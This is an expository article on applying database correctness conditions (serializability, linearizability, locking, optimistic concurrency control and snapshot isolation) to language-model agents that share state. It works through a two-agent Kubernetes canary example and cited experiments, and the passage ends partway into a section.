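# Serializability and linearizability as models for AI agents that share state

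## What serializability and linearizability guarantee

Serializability and linearizability are correctness conditions for programs that use the same data at the same time. Serializability comes from the database theory of the 1970s and applies to transactions, which are groups of reads and writes meant to take effect as a unit. It holds when the result of overlapping transactions could have come from running them one at a time in some order. Linearizability comes from the theory of concurrent objects and applies to a smaller unit, a single operation on a single object, such as adding an item to a queue. It holds when each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its call and its response.

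Both conditions now matter for language-model agents. An agent here is a language model run in a loop that reads and changes outside state through tool calls, which are requests to open a file, query a database or restart a service. Developers run several agents at once on the same code repository, computing cluster or document, and *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) starts from this practice. Agents also share notes and long-term memory. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni et al., 2026) warns that agents with a common memory overwrite each other and read outdated facts, and that nobody has formally defined consistency for such a memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes serializability, a definition from databases, as the standard.

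Yannakakis, Papadimitriou and Kung (1979) contrasted operating systems, whose processes cooperate and monitor one another, with databases, whose users don't know about one another. Database concurrency control exists to protect users from the effects of not knowing. Two agents that different people start on the same repository are in much the same position as those users, which is a reason to apply database models to them.

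### Transactions, histories and conflicts

Suppose a file holds a number x, currently 100. Agent A is asked to add 10 to x, and agent B is asked to double it. Each agent reads the file, works out the new value and writes it back. If A finishes before B starts, x goes to 110 and then to 220. If B goes first, x goes to 200 and then to 210. Whoever assigns the tasks without specifying an order must accept either result.

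The two reads and two writes can interleave in six ways, and two of the six are the serial runs just described. In the other four, both agents read 100 before either writes. A writes 110, B writes 200, and the later write overwrites the earlier one. Both agents did their arithmetic correctly and will report success, but no serial run could produce 110 or 200. Database theorists call this a lost update, in which one write silently replaces another even though it was computed from the older value.

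To reason about such cases in general, Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *Serializability Theory*, a chapter of their textbook on concurrency control, strip a transaction down to its reads, its writes, their order, and a final commit or abort. A commit makes the writes permanent and an abort cancels them. A history is the recorded order in which the operations of several transactions took place. With rA(x) for a read of x by A and wA(x) for a write, the run that ends at 200 has the history

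rA(x) rB(x) wA(x) wB(x).

Two operations from different transactions conflict if they access the same item and at least one of them is a write. Order matters when operations conflict. Two agents can read a file in either order without changing the result, but a read can return different contents depending on whether it comes before or after a write.

The model omits the values and whatever the program computes between its operations. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that each written value could be any function of everything the transaction has read so far. If x had started at 0, the faulty interleaving in which A writes last would have left 10, the same result as doubling first and then adding. The theory still rejects that history because the same interleaving gives a wrong result when x starts at 100.

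This pessimistic assumption suits agents well, because a language model's next write may depend on anything in its context. The theory can also handle randomness in the model's output. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman treat outside input as a read of a private item that no other transaction touches, and a random draw can be treated the same way. Randomness becomes a problem later, if someone has to rerun the task.

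A history is serial if each transaction finishes before the next one starts. It is serializable if, counting only committed transactions, it is equivalent to some serial history of the same transactions. In *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates*, Papadimitriou (1979) gave the argument for using this as the standard of correctness. If every transaction, run alone, takes the database from one consistent state to another, then any serial run keeps the database consistent, and so does any run equivalent to a serial one. Programmers can therefore check each transaction separately and ignore the possible interleavings, whose number grows very rapidly as transactions are added.

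Kung and Papadimitriou (1979) studied how much concurrency a scheduler can permit given the information it has. According to *Discussing "An optimality theory of concurrency control for databases"* (2019), they found that serializability is the best a scheduler can achieve with purely syntactic information, meaning the names of the items that each step touches. More permissive rules require some knowledge of what the data and the computations mean.

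### The precedence graph

Checking a history against every serial order would be slow, since n transactions can be ordered in n! ways. The precedence graph avoids this. It has a node for each committed transaction and an arrow from T to U whenever an operation of T conflicts with a later operation of U. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman prove that a history is serializable exactly when this graph has no cycle. Serializable here means that all conflicting operations occur in the same order as in some serial run.

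In the lost update, A read x before B wrote it, which gives an arrow from A to B. B also read x before A wrote it, which gives an arrow from B to A. A would have to come both before and after B, so no serial order is possible.

If the graph is acyclic, its transactions can be arranged in a line so that every arrow points forward, and running them one at a time in that order has the same effect as the original history. To see why, suppose an operation p in transaction T conflicts with a later operation q in transaction U. The graph then has an arrow from T to U, so T runs before U in the serial history and p still comes before q. Both histories therefore order all conflicting operations the same way, and one can be turned into the other by swapping neighbouring operations that don't conflict, which doesn't change the effect. Often several such orders are possible, and the history is equivalent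 to the serial run for each of them.

The theorem also holds for operations other than reads and writes, if we say that two operations conflict when their order can affect what they return or the state they leave. Two commands that each add to a counter and return nothing do not conflict. "Add 10" and "double" do, because starting from 100 they leave 220 in one order and 210 in the other. But if the file offered "add 10" and "double" as single indivisible commands, each agent's task would be one operation, and no interleaving could lose an update. The tools a developer gives agents therefore affect how easily they can interfere with each other. An agent that can only read and write whole files has more ways to overwrite another agent's work than one with a command for the specific change it wants.

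The precedence test is safe, but it rejects some harmless histories. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both write the files x and y without reading them. On x, agent 1 writes first; on y, agent 2 does. Agent 3 then overwrites both files and commits, and agent 1 commits last. The graph has a cycle between 1 and 2. Yet nobody ever read the mixture, and both files end up exactly as if 1, 2 and 3 had run in that order. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman call such a history view serializable: every read takes its value from the same write as in some serial run, and the last write to each item is the same too. (They ask for this at every intermediate stage of committed work, so that a crash halfway does no harm.)

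No one knows an efficient general method for deciding whether a history is serializable in this broader sense, a problem Papadimitriou proved to be NP-complete. If U read x from T, then T must precede U, and a third transaction V that also wrote x may go before T or after U, but not between them. The precedence test avoids this choice by using the order in which the writes actually happened. The view test requires finding a combination of choices that produces no cycle, and each choice may rule out others.

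Papadimitriou showed how to encode logical formulas in these choices. Each variable in the formula becomes an either/or choice that stands for true or false. Each clause becomes a ring of arrows that closes into a cycle exactly when every term of the clause is false. An acyclic combination of choices therefore corresponds to an assignment that makes the formula true, and finding such an assignment is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. So no efficient scheduler can accept exactly the serializable histories unless P = NP.

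The precedence test, by contrast, takes time at most proportional to the number of items times the square of the number of transactions. It gives up little, since the two tests agree if every transaction reads each item before writing it, as an agent does when it opens, edits and saves a file.

### Linearizability and the locality theorem

Herlihy and Wing (1990), in *Linearizability*, begin with objects rather than transactions. An object has a name, a set of possible values and a fixed set of operations. Its history records each call and each response as separate events, because operations take time and may overlap. The object also has a sequential specification, which defines what each operation must do when operations run one at a time. For a first-in, first-out queue, "add" puts an item at the back, and "remove" takes and returns the item at the front.

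A history is linearizable if its operations can be arranged in a single sequence that meets two requirements. Every response must be the one the sequential specification gives for that sequence. And if one operation returned before another was called, it must come earlier in the sequence. Operations that overlapped in time may appear in either order.

If two agents add the items "a" and "b" to a queue in overlapping calls, linearizability allows "b" to be removed first afterwards, since "b" may have gone in first. If the call that added "a" had returned before the call to add "b" began, removing "b" first would break linearizability, because an observer could have seen that "a" went in first.

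An agent whose tool call has timed out doesn't know whether the change went through. The definition of linearizability therefore allows a pending call, one that has not yet returned, to be either completed with a suitable response, as if it had taken effect, or dropped from the sequence, as if it hadn't. The original paper's treatment of pending calls contained an error that went uncorrected for decades. In *Linearizability: A Typo*, Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021) noticed that the published definition, read literally, places no real-time constraint on these calls. A process could then read the value 1 from a register that holds 0, and the history would count as linearizable if another process later called "write 1" and never got a response. Adding a missing prime sign to a formula repairs the definition.

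Sela and colleagues also prove that the repaired definition is equivalent to the informal picture most people have in mind. In that picture, each operation that takes effect has a linearization point, an instant after its call and before its response (or, for a pending call, before the history ends). The operations, ordered by their linearization points, must obey the sequential specification.

The property that makes linearizability so convenient is locality. Herlihy and Wing proved that a history over many objects is linearizable if and only if the history of each object, taken separately, is linearizable. Linearization points make it easy to see why. Choose the points for each object on its own. They all lie on one common timeline, so merging them gives a single order for the whole system. Within that order each object still behaves according to its specification, and each operation still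 sits between its own call and response. Separate teams can therefore build a linearizable file store and a linearizable task queue with no knowledge of each other, and the two together are linearizable without further work. (Under the misprinted definition this theorem fails, which is the best reason to care about the misprint.)

Serializability is not local, so each object's history can be serializable when the combined history is not. Suppose two budgets, x and y, hold 100 each, and their owner allows either one to go negative as long as the total does not. Agents A and B both read the two budgets and find a total of 200. A then spends 150 from x, and B spends 150 from y. Each budget ends at −50, and the total is −100.

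Each budget's history is serializable on its own. On x, B's read came before A's write, so "B, then A" is a valid serial order. On y, A's read came before B's write, so "A, then B" is a valid serial order. These orders contradict each other, so the combined history is not serializable. Herlihy and Wing make the same point with a pair of queues. Serializability does not tie a transaction to a single instant shared by all the objects, so each object's history can have a different serial order. Serializable transactions across several stores therefore require the stores to follow a common protocol. This is a serious demand for agents, since one task may use a repository, a ticket system and a cloud provider whose makers have never coordinated with each other.

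Herlihy and Wing also point out that in a linearizable system, an operation that the specification defines for every state of the object never has to wait for another pending operation to finish. Serializability does not guarantee this. Once A and B have each read both budgets and neither has written, their writes cannot both go ahead, so one agent must abandon its attempt and start again. Protocols force this restart in different ways, some through a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other, but the conflict arises under all of them.

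### Single operations and whole tasks

Neither condition implies the other, and the gap runs in both directions.

The lost update shows that tasks built from linearizable operations may not be serializable. Every read of x returned the latest value written, and every write took effect at an instant between its call and its response, so the file's history is linearizable when the file is treated as an object with two operations, read and write. A store with linearizable reads and writes ensures that no agent sees a half-finished write or a value older than the last completed write, but the guarantee doesn't cover what an agent does with a value after reading it.

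Conversely, an execution can be serializable but not linearizable. Suppose A's only task is to write 110 to x, and B's is to read x. A writes and receives confirmation. A minute later B reads x, and a cache that has not yet updated returns the old value, 100. If each task is a transaction, this is serializable because the order "B, then A" explains every value, and plain serializability allows any order, even one that contradicts the real-time order. It is not linearizable, because B began its read after A's write was confirmed.

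Strict serializability closes this gap by adding a real-time requirement. A history is strictly serializable if it is equivalent to a serial history in which every transaction comes after all those that ended before it began. Herlihy and Wing point out that linearizability is the special case in which every transaction consists of one operation on one object.

Reversals of this kind can happen without an out-of-date cache, as in this history from Papadimitriou, with agents in place of his abstract transactions. Agent 1 reads a configuration file and begins a long job. Agent 2 replaces the file and finishes. Agent 3 then starts, writes a report and an index, and finishes. Finally, agent 1 overwrites the report. Agent 1 read the old configuration, so it must come before agent 2. Its report replaced agent 3's, so it must come after agent 3. The only equivalent serial order is therefore 3, 1,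 2, even though agent 2 finished before agent 3 started.

Serializability allows results in which two tasks appear to have run in reverse order, even though one finished before the other started. Papadimitriou called this counterintuitive and noted that some people wanted to forbid it. There is more reason to forbid it with agents, because the reversal requires a long task that overlaps several short ones, and agents are meant for long tasks. Also, a person who waits for agent 2 to finish before starting agent 3 presumably wants agent 3's work to come after agent 2's.

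Herlihy and Wing thought serializability suited databases, where ordinary programmers need to preserve rules that span many items. They thought linearizability suited systems such as multiprocessor operating systems, where specialists reason explicitly about concurrency and write their own synchronisation. Agents don't quite match either case, because their tasks span many items, as database transactions do, but much of the state they use is in separate services that no single transaction covers.

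### Snapshot isolation and write skew

Many databases offer something weaker than serializability because it lets more work proceed at once. The best-known example is snapshot isolation, which *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined while criticising the definitions in the SQL standard. Each transaction sees a snapshot of the data committed as of its start, plus its own writes. When it tries to commit, the system aborts it if another transaction that committed in the meantime wrote any of the same items. This rule is called "first committer wins".

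Snapshot isolation prevents lost updates. Suppose A and B both start from a snapshot in which x is 100, and B commits 200. When A tries to commit 110, the system finds that B has written x since A's snapshot and aborts A. A then starts over from a fresh snapshot, reads 200 and writes 210.

The check finds no conflict between the two budgets because A wrote only x and B wrote only y, so both transactions commit. Berenson and colleagues call this anomaly write skew: two transactions read overlapping data, write different items, and together break a rule that each alone would have kept. Their example is a bank that lets individual accounts go negative as long as the combined balance does not.

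Berenson and colleagues give another example, which is closer to what agents do. A rule says that the tasks on a list may add up to no more than eight hours. Two transactions each read the list, find seven hours of tasks, and insert a new one-hour task. They write no item in common, and the list ends at nine hours. Both transactions relied on the absence of further entries rather than on any particular entry, so Berenson and colleagues let a "data item" be a whole table, or everything that matches a search condition, including entries that don't exist yet. An agent relies on an absence in the same way when it searches a repository for uses of a function, finds none, and deletes the function.

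Write skew is harder to notice than a lost update, which a person can discover by looking for an agent's work and finding it gone. After write skew, all the work is present, and each agent's part is correct given what that agent read. Only someone who knows the rule that the combined writes break, and checks it, will see the error.

### What the theory takes for granted

These guarantees rest on five assumptions about the transactions and the systems that run them. Some are part of the definitions, while others belong only to the protocols that enforce the guarantees. This distinction helps in working out what carries over to agents.

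Papadimitriou's argument for serializability assumes that each transaction preserves consistency when it runs alone. If an agent misreads its instructions and deletes the wrong directory, a serial run will contain that mistake too, and a serializable run is allowed to reproduce it. Lyu and colleagues restate the assumption for an executor that behaves randomly. They assume that an agent fulfills its intent when it runs alone from a state that satisfies its premises. This is a strong assumption for a language model. It also complicates experiments, because a wrong final state may come from the interleaving or from an agent that would have failed even when running alone.

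The next assumption is that each transaction's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes, is known. Kung and Papadimitriou could assume this because their transaction systems consist of "prespecified transaction programs", and Papadimitriou's model attaches a read set and a write set to every transaction. The precedence-graph theorem doesn't require the footprint in advance, but it does require every read and write to appear in the history, because an unrecorded read leaves an arrow out of the graph and may hide a cycle. Agents search whole repositories and list everything in a cluster, so their read sets are very broad. Lyu and colleagues add that a command can affect more than the objects it names, as when a change to a cluster's configuration causes the cluster to make further changes by itself.

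Serializability also assumes that the system can reverse a write. Its definition excludes aborted transactions from the history, which is legitimate if an abort removes all their effects. Even a database has to restrict writes to ensure this. Suppose T writes x, U overwrites it, and T aborts. Restoring the value x had before T would erase U's write. But if the system leaves x alone and U later aborts, undoing U's write would restore the value written by T, which had already aborted. Berenson and colleagues therefore argue that every isolation level, even the weakest, should prevent one transaction from overwriting another's uncommitted write. An agent that has sent an email or restarted a live service has no earlier value to restore, and deleting its transaction from the history doesn't undo what it did.

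The definitions don't require transactions to be short. Papadimitriou's model explicitly allows a "possibly lengthy local computation" between a transaction's reads and its writes, and the theorems hold however long that takes. Length does affect performance under the protocols that enforce serializability. In two-phase locking, a transaction takes all its locks before it releases any, and makes others wait for as long as it holds them. In optimistic concurrency control, transactions run without locks and are checked for conflicts at the end, so a long one has more time to run into a conflict. Berenson and colleagues described the same weakness in snapshot isolation in 1995. They wrote that a long transaction competing with short ones over the same data will probably abort, because it is unlikely to be the first to write everything it writes.

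The last assumption is that retrying a transaction takes little work. A system that runs its transactions one at a time never needs to retry because of a conflict, but it gives up all concurrency. If a protocol lets two transactions both read before either writes, as A and B did with the budgets, only one of them can go on, and the classical remedy is to abort the other and run it again. Rerunning a program that adds 10 to a number takes almost no time and does the same job as the first attempt. An agent needs minutes of model inference to try again, and it may choose a different plan, which reads different files and conflicts with another agent.

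## Two agents changing one Kubernetes cluster, under locks and under retries

Kubernetes is a system for running software on a cluster of machines. Its users write records called deployments, each of which specifies a container image (a packaged copy of a program) and the number of copies, or replicas, to run. An agent with access to the cluster can list deployments, create them or change their images, and each change acts on the running system at once.

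Lyu and colleagues had two agents work on such a cluster at the same time. A faulty rollout had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) on a bad image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image, a task taken word for word from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark of cluster incidents. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of geo. A canary is a second deployment that takes a small share of live traffic, so that problems show up before a full release. The canary, named geo-canary, had to copy whatever image geo currently had. Both agents ran on deepseek-v4-flash, a low-cost model.

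### The run, second by second

A starts by listing the deployments. Three have the wrong image, and A settles on repairing those three. At 4.5 seconds B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one. At 6.1 seconds B creates geo-canary with that image. A's list doesn't include the canary, because A made the list before the canary existed. At 8.2 seconds A restores the correct image on its three deployments. (In a later replay of the same workload, A's write to geo comes at 15.7 seconds, but the order of events is the same.)

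A then makes a closing check and sees the canary, which now appears in the listing, but decides that it is not part of the incident. Both agents report success. Geo-canary has zero replicas, so nothing is running the bad image yet and no alarm goes off. The fault would surface at the next release window, when live traffic reaches the canary.

Neither serial order leads to this state, because both leave geo-canary on the correct image. If A goes first, B copies an image that A has already corrected. If B goes first, A's listing shows four deployments on the wrong image, and A repairs all four, including geo-canary.

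The precedence graph for this run has two nodes, A and B. A listed the deployments before B added one, which gives an arrow from A to B. B read geo's image before A changed it, which gives an arrow from B to A. The arrows form a cycle, so the run is not serializable.

The arrow from A to B exists only if "all deployments in the cluster" counts as an item that A read. If a log recorded only the individual deployments that each agent inspected or changed, every remaining arrow would lead from B to A, and the run would wrongly appear equivalent to "B, then A".

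Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every read returned the current state and every write was justified when the agent made it. That is true of everything up to the repairs, but less clear for the closing check, when A saw the canary and left it alone. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. That chance depended on timing, since A would have had nothing to notice if B had read geo's image early and created the canary just after A's closing check.

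### Separate writes and snapshots

A common way to keep agents from interfering is to give each one its own files to change. Claude Code's Agent Teams, for example, prompts agents to work on separate sets of files. The two agents on the cluster already met this condition, since A wrote to geo, profile and reservation, and B wrote only to geo-canary. They still interfered because each agent relied on something the other was about to change.

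Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, considered a stricter partition, under which transactions can run at the same time only if they have no data in common, including data they only read. This would have prevented the canary failure by making A and B take turns, since both use geo. Eswaran and colleagues gave up the idea because it is usually impossible to tell in advance which data a transaction will use. That is even harder for an agent, which works out its plan as it goes, than for the ordinary programs they had in mind, whose code exists before they run.

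Snapshot isolation would also allow this failure, because A and B write no item in common. It is a case of write skew in the form *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) describes, where one transaction reads x and writes y while the other reads y and writes x. Here x is geo's image, y is the set of deployments, and the broken rule is that the canary should run the same image as geo.

Some current databases still accept this weakness. Amazon's distributed database Aurora DSQL offers snapshot isolation and nothing stronger. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) explains that reads are much more common than writes, so the system aborts far fewer transactions by checking only for colliding writes than it would if it checked reads too. Its designers help customers work around write skew, for instance with schemas that force two transactions to write the same item whenever together they could break a business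 rule. On the cluster, a tool for creating canaries could likewise put a marker on the deployment it copies. A and B would then both have written to geo, and one would have had to start again. This works only if someone thinks of the rule before building the tool.

Kubernetes' own check is narrower still. Each object carries a version number, and the cluster rejects an update based on an old version, as support.tools' *kubernetes apply client side vs server side* explains. The check would have stopped A from overwriting a change to geo that A hadn't seen. But no one else had changed geo, and the canary was a new object, so both writes would pass.

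### Two-phase locking

Locks can prevent the failure because they cover reads as well as writes. An agent takes a read lock on an item before reading it and a write lock before changing it. Several agents may hold read locks on the same item, but a write lock excludes all other agents.

Locking each item only while using it can still leave data inconsistent. Eswaran and colleagues show this with two numbers, x and y, that must always be equal. Transaction T adds 100 to both, and transaction U doubles both. Suppose both start at 100. T locks x, raises it to 200 and releases it. U then locks both numbers, doubles x to 400 and y to 200, and releases them. Finally, T locks y and raises it to 300. Now x is 400 and y is 300, even though the two transactions never used the same number at the same time.

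Two-phase locking fixes this. A transaction acquires locks in a growing phase, then only releases them in a shrinking phase. T broke this rule by locking y after releasing x.

The rule guarantees serializability because every arrow in the precedence graph leads to a transaction whose first lock release came later. An arrow from T to U means that both used some item x, the two uses conflict, and T's came first. U could lock x only after T had released it, and U had not yet released any locks because it was still acquiring them. T's first release therefore came before U's. Since this holds for every arrow, the graph has no cycle, and the history is equivalent to running the transactions one at a time in the order of their first releases.

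Eswaran and colleagues also proved that for any transaction that breaks the rule, there is another that obeys it and can still produce a non-serializable history with the first. A transaction must therefore follow the rule if it runs alongside unknown others, as it does when different people start agents on one cluster.

A also needs protection against the canary, a deployment that doesn't exist yet. Eswaran and colleagues called such missing items phantoms and proposed locking a condition instead of a list of items. In their example, a lock on all accounts located in Napa also stops anyone from adding a Napa account. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary conditions overlap, so they restricted the locks to simple comparisons between a field and a constant. "All deployments in this cluster" meets this restriction, but an agent that types shell commands doesn't declare any condition.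 Lyu and colleagues address this by passing every tool call through a software layer in which each tool declares what it reads and writes.

With locks, the canary case finishes correctly in 53.1 seconds. That is slightly slower than running the agents one after the other, which takes 50.2 seconds.

The delays come from the same two conflicts that formed the cycle in the graph. Both agents read widely at the start and keep their read locks. B then requests a write lock to create geo-canary, but A's read lock on the whole listing covers it, so B waits for A. A requests one to change geo, but B holds a read lock on it, so each agent is waiting for the other and they deadlock at about 16 seconds.

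A deadlock detector picks B as the victim. B loses its work and its locks, and A goes ahead with all three repairs. B starts again, but its first read is blocked by a write lock that A will hold until it commits, so B waits again. Once A has finished, B redoes the whole task. B has spent about 21 seconds suspended.

A could have released its locks on geo earlier without breaking the two-phase rule, provided it needed no more locks. But systems usually hold write locks until the transaction ends, so that they can undo it if it aborts. An agent also has a reason to keep its locks, since it rarely knows whether it will need another one.

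### Optimistic concurrency control

Kung and Robinson (1981) observed in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* that locks often guard against conflicts that would never have occurred. If two transactions each use one of n equally popular items, they use the same item only about one time in n. Letting them run without locks and repairing the occasional conflict may take less work.

Under their method, a transaction has up to three phases. In the read phase, it can read any data but writes only to private copies. In the validation phase, the system compares the transaction's read set with the write sets of all transactions that committed after it began. If they overlap, the system discards the copies and restarts the transaction. Otherwise, the write phase makes the copies public. In the simplest version, only one transaction at a time may validate and write.

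This makes the transactions serializable in commit order. Suppose T commits before U. T can't have read anything U wrote, because U's writes were still private. If U read an item before T changed it, U fails validation. If both wrote the same item, U's version replaces T's. So every arrow between committed transactions goes from the earlier commit to the later one.

Kung and Robinson let a transaction that could fail repeatedly restart while barring all others from committing, which amounts to locking the entire database against writes. The system can also store only a limited number of old write sets, so a transaction whose read phase outlasts them fails validation automatically, even if nothing it read has changed. Kung and Robinson accepted this because they assumed that such long transactions would be very rare. An agent that works for an hour beside thousands of short database transactions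 would be one of them.

In the canary case, optimistic control takes 63.7 seconds and gives the correct result. Neither agent waits during the first pass. A finishes first and commits. B then fails validation because it began by auditing the whole cluster, so its read set includes all three deployments that A repaired. B discards about 32 seconds of work and starts over.

B's two passes, at about 32 seconds each, account for nearly all of the 63.7 seconds. The two tasks take 50.2 seconds when run one after the other, so A needs only about 18. B would have lost less time by waiting for A to finish than it did by starting at once and having to run again.

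B's validation would also have failed if profile or reservation had changed, even though only geo's image mattered to the canary. The abort didn't identify the stale value, so B had to repeat the audit and rebuild a deployment in which only one field was wrong.

An earlier check would have reduced the loss. Agent A changed geo at around 16 seconds, and a system that checked for conflicts at every write could have stopped agent B then instead of at 32 seconds. Lyu and colleagues say their optimistic arm uses this "eager" validation, but in their account of the canary run, B fails at commit.

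### Ten workloads built to conflict

To see whether the canary results were typical, Lyu and colleagues built ten workloads with two agents each. They took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, which simulates office work with email, calendars and customer records. The tasks in both benchmarks are independent of each other, so the researchers wrote the second agent's task in each workload by hand so that the pair would produce a known concurrency anomaly.

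They also wrote checks by hand for each workload, which accept a final state only if it matches one of the two serial orders. All the agents used deepseek-v4-flash, which can solve these tasks when it works alone, so most wrong final states should come from the interleaving and not from an incapable agent. Each workload ran ten times under each protocol, for a hundred trials per protocol. A trial counted as a failure if the system aborted the same agent five times in a row. One of the five protocols was the team's own, which notifies agents of conflicts so that they can repair their work. The other four gave these results:

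| Protocol | Canary case | Canary image | Mean speed, ten workloads (serial = 1) | Restarts per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 50.2 s | correct | 1.00 | none |
| Uncoordinated | 31.8 s | wrong | about 1.5 | none |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | correct | 1.04 | 0.81 (deadlocks) |
| Optimistic | 63.7 s | correct | 0.93 | 0.95 (aborts) |

Uncoordinated agents were faster than serial execution, but only 13% of their trials ended in an acceptable state. The speedup was well below twofold because a pair isn't finished until its slower agent is. Locking and optimistic control raised correctness sharply but eliminated nearly all the time savings. Optimistic control also used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for) as serial execution, and 2.33 times as many on the worst workload.

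Lyu and colleagues trace the deadlocks to the way agents work. Both agents read widely at the start, so they hold read locks on many of the same items. When each then tries to change an item the other has read, neither can proceed. A database programmer can avoid some of these deadlocks by taking a write lock at the first read, but that requires already knowing which items the task will change. An agent that locked everything it might change would make the other wait from the start, so the two would run almost serially.

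The researchers designed the second tasks to conflict, so the experiment measures the effects of conflicts but not their frequency. If pairs without a conflict ran at the uncoordinated speed of 1.5 and pairs with one ran at 0.93, optimistic control would take less time on average than serial execution until roughly four pairs in five conflicted. Every abort would still use extra tokens. Locking and optimistic control may therefore do much better on ordinary workloads than they did here.

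How much better depends on what counts as a conflict. Two agents with unrelated tasks will still collide under either protocol if one lists the whole cluster and the other changes anything in it. Kung and Robinson expected optimistic control to work well when running transactions touch only a tiny part of the data. Agents that search entire repositories don't meet that condition. The experiment used only two agents at a time, and a larger group would have more chances to collide.

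### Why a live system has no private buffer and no rollback

Both protocols need a way to discard unfinished work. Optimistic concurrency control writes to private copies and publishes them at commit. Two-phase locking changes the real data, and if it has to abort a transaction to break a deadlock, it restores the old values. Lyu and colleagues point out that a live cluster supports neither method.

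A private copy would have to be a second cluster with the same running services, traffic and outside connections. In Kung and Robinson's design, publishing a copy is quick because the system only swaps two addresses in memory, but there is no comparable way to swap a running cluster. Buffering the agent's commands until the end doesn't work either. An agent debugging a service changes something and looks at what happens, but a buffered command has no effect to observe.

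Rollback fails for a different reason. Kubernetes can restore an earlier configuration, but it can't undo what happened under the later one. If a deployment has processed orders or sent messages, deleting it doesn't reverse them. B's canary is an unusually easy case, because it has zero replicas and has run nothing, so deleting it undoes it completely.

Even so, when the locking arm aborted an agent, it had to reverse the agent's writes, using undo actions that each tool had registered in advance. Such actions are called compensations. An ordinary cluster doesn't supply them, so the times for locking depend on compensations that a developer would have to build.

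Under the definition in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's whole task is one transaction, which commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves the rules that the data must obey. Otherwise, the system must roll back or compensate for the intermediate effects until no invalid ones remain. This is a reasonable goal, but the definition doesn't provide a way to recall a sent message.

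### Adaptive locking inside a database

A database does offer buffers and rollback, so an agent that works only through SQL, the standard database language, faces just the problem of time. *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a flight-booking agent that used a model the paper identifies as ChatGPT-4.0. The agent's transactions lasted about 20 seconds on average, against 0.3 milliseconds for ordinary ones. When the agent received the same request again, less than half of its plan matched the earlier one. This rules out a known remedy for repeated aborts, which is to lock the items the failed attempt used and then rerun the transaction.

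Zhou and colleagues found that the agent reads and writes in a regular pattern. It explores broadly, narrows its options, and then books. The booking phase accounts for over 90% of the writes but touches only 3% of the rows. A lock taken during exploration would therefore block others for a long time to protect data that rarely changes, while an abort during booking would waste nearly all the agent's reasoning.

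Their system, ATCC, starts every transaction without locks. It then estimates the transaction's phase from signals such as the pauses between queries and the growth of its write set. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical score) decides when to switch to locks and whether to lock everything or only heavily used rows. At the switch, ATCC checks that the rows it is about to lock haven't changed since the transaction read them. If two transactions want the same lock, ATCC gives priority to the one with more invested in it, measured by its queries, waiting time, retries and estimated reasoning time.

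ATCC also keeps new values private until commit, even for rows with a write lock. Other transactions can keep reading the last committed value while the agent thinks, as long as they don't need a lock themselves.

In the flight-booking test, 80% of the clients were agents and the rest ran short conventional transactions. ATCC completed about 2.5 agent transactions per second, twice as many as a version of two-phase locking and 2.5 times as many as Silo, an optimistic system. Silo handled the short transactions well, but these kept invalidating what the agents had read. With locking, the short transactions performed poorly, and total throughput was about a tenth of ATCC's. The slowest agent transactions (the 99.99th percentile) took about 70 seconds under ATCC and 290 seconds under locking.

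Zhou and colleagues estimated that ATCC used about 13,000 tokens per transaction, compared with 33,000 for Silo. They calculated token use from the number of queries and the abort rate, so the difference mostly reflects ATCC's fewer aborts. They also report throughput up to four orders of magnitude higher than other systems, but that figure comes from standard database benchmarks in which random delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds stood in for the agent's thinking. The flight-booking test is better evidence for real agents, and ATCC's gains there were much smaller.

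ATCC shows that the choice between locks and retries can change during a task, at least when the data sits in one database. ATCC would not carry over directly to the cluster, because A's repair of geo takes effect as soon as A makes it and B has no earlier committed version to read.

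## The same cluster when agents are told of conflicts and repair their own work

Under optimistic control, agent B had to throw away a whole audit and a finished deployment because one field, the image, was out of date. CoAgent, the software layer that Lyu and colleagues put between the agents and the cluster, leaves B's work in place and lets B correct it. When one agent changes something that another has already read, CoAgent notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change affects its plan and, if so, corrects the parts that relied on the old value.

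A database can't hand the problem back to a transaction in this way, because a transaction is a fixed program that can't judge whether a changed value matters. An agent's context holds its instructions and everything it has read and done, so it can make that judgment. If an agent is told that another agent has appended a line to a log it read earlier, it can ignore the notice and carry on, whereas optimistic concurrency control would have restarted it.

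### Why notices to everyone never stop

The simplest version of this idea does not order the agents. All agents write to the live state, and CoAgent notifies every agent that has read the changed item. Lyu and colleagues show that such a run may never finish.

Suppose x and y are both 8. Agent 1 has to set x to half of y, and agent 2 has to set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. Each then gets a notice that the value it read has dropped to 4, and corrects its own result to 2. The corrections set off two more notices, the values fall to 1, and the halving goes on without end. Neither agent makes a mistake, but they are in a livelock: both keep acting and neither finishes. (With whole numbers, rounding down would stop the run at 0 and 0. That is no better, since the serial runs end with 4 and 2 in one order or the other.)

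Each agent tries to keep its own equation true for the current values, and both equations hold at once only when x and y are 0. In a serial run, the first agent's equation stops being true as soon as the second agent writes, but this does no harm because the first agent has already finished.

Now suppose the agents have a fixed order, with agent 1 first, and notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Both agents read 8 and write 4, as before. Agent 2 gets a notice that x is now 4 and corrects y to 2. Agent 1 gets no notice about y, so the run stops at x = 4 and y = 2, as if agent 1 had run first and agent 2 second.

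One-way notices alone are not enough. Suppose agent 2 writes y = 4 before agent 1 has read anything. Agent 1 then reads 4 and sets x to 2, and agent 2 corrects y to 1. No serial run ends with x = 2 and y = 1. Agent 1 must instead read the 8 that y held before agent 2 changed it, so reads have to follow the fixed order as well.

### Ranks, reads and late writes

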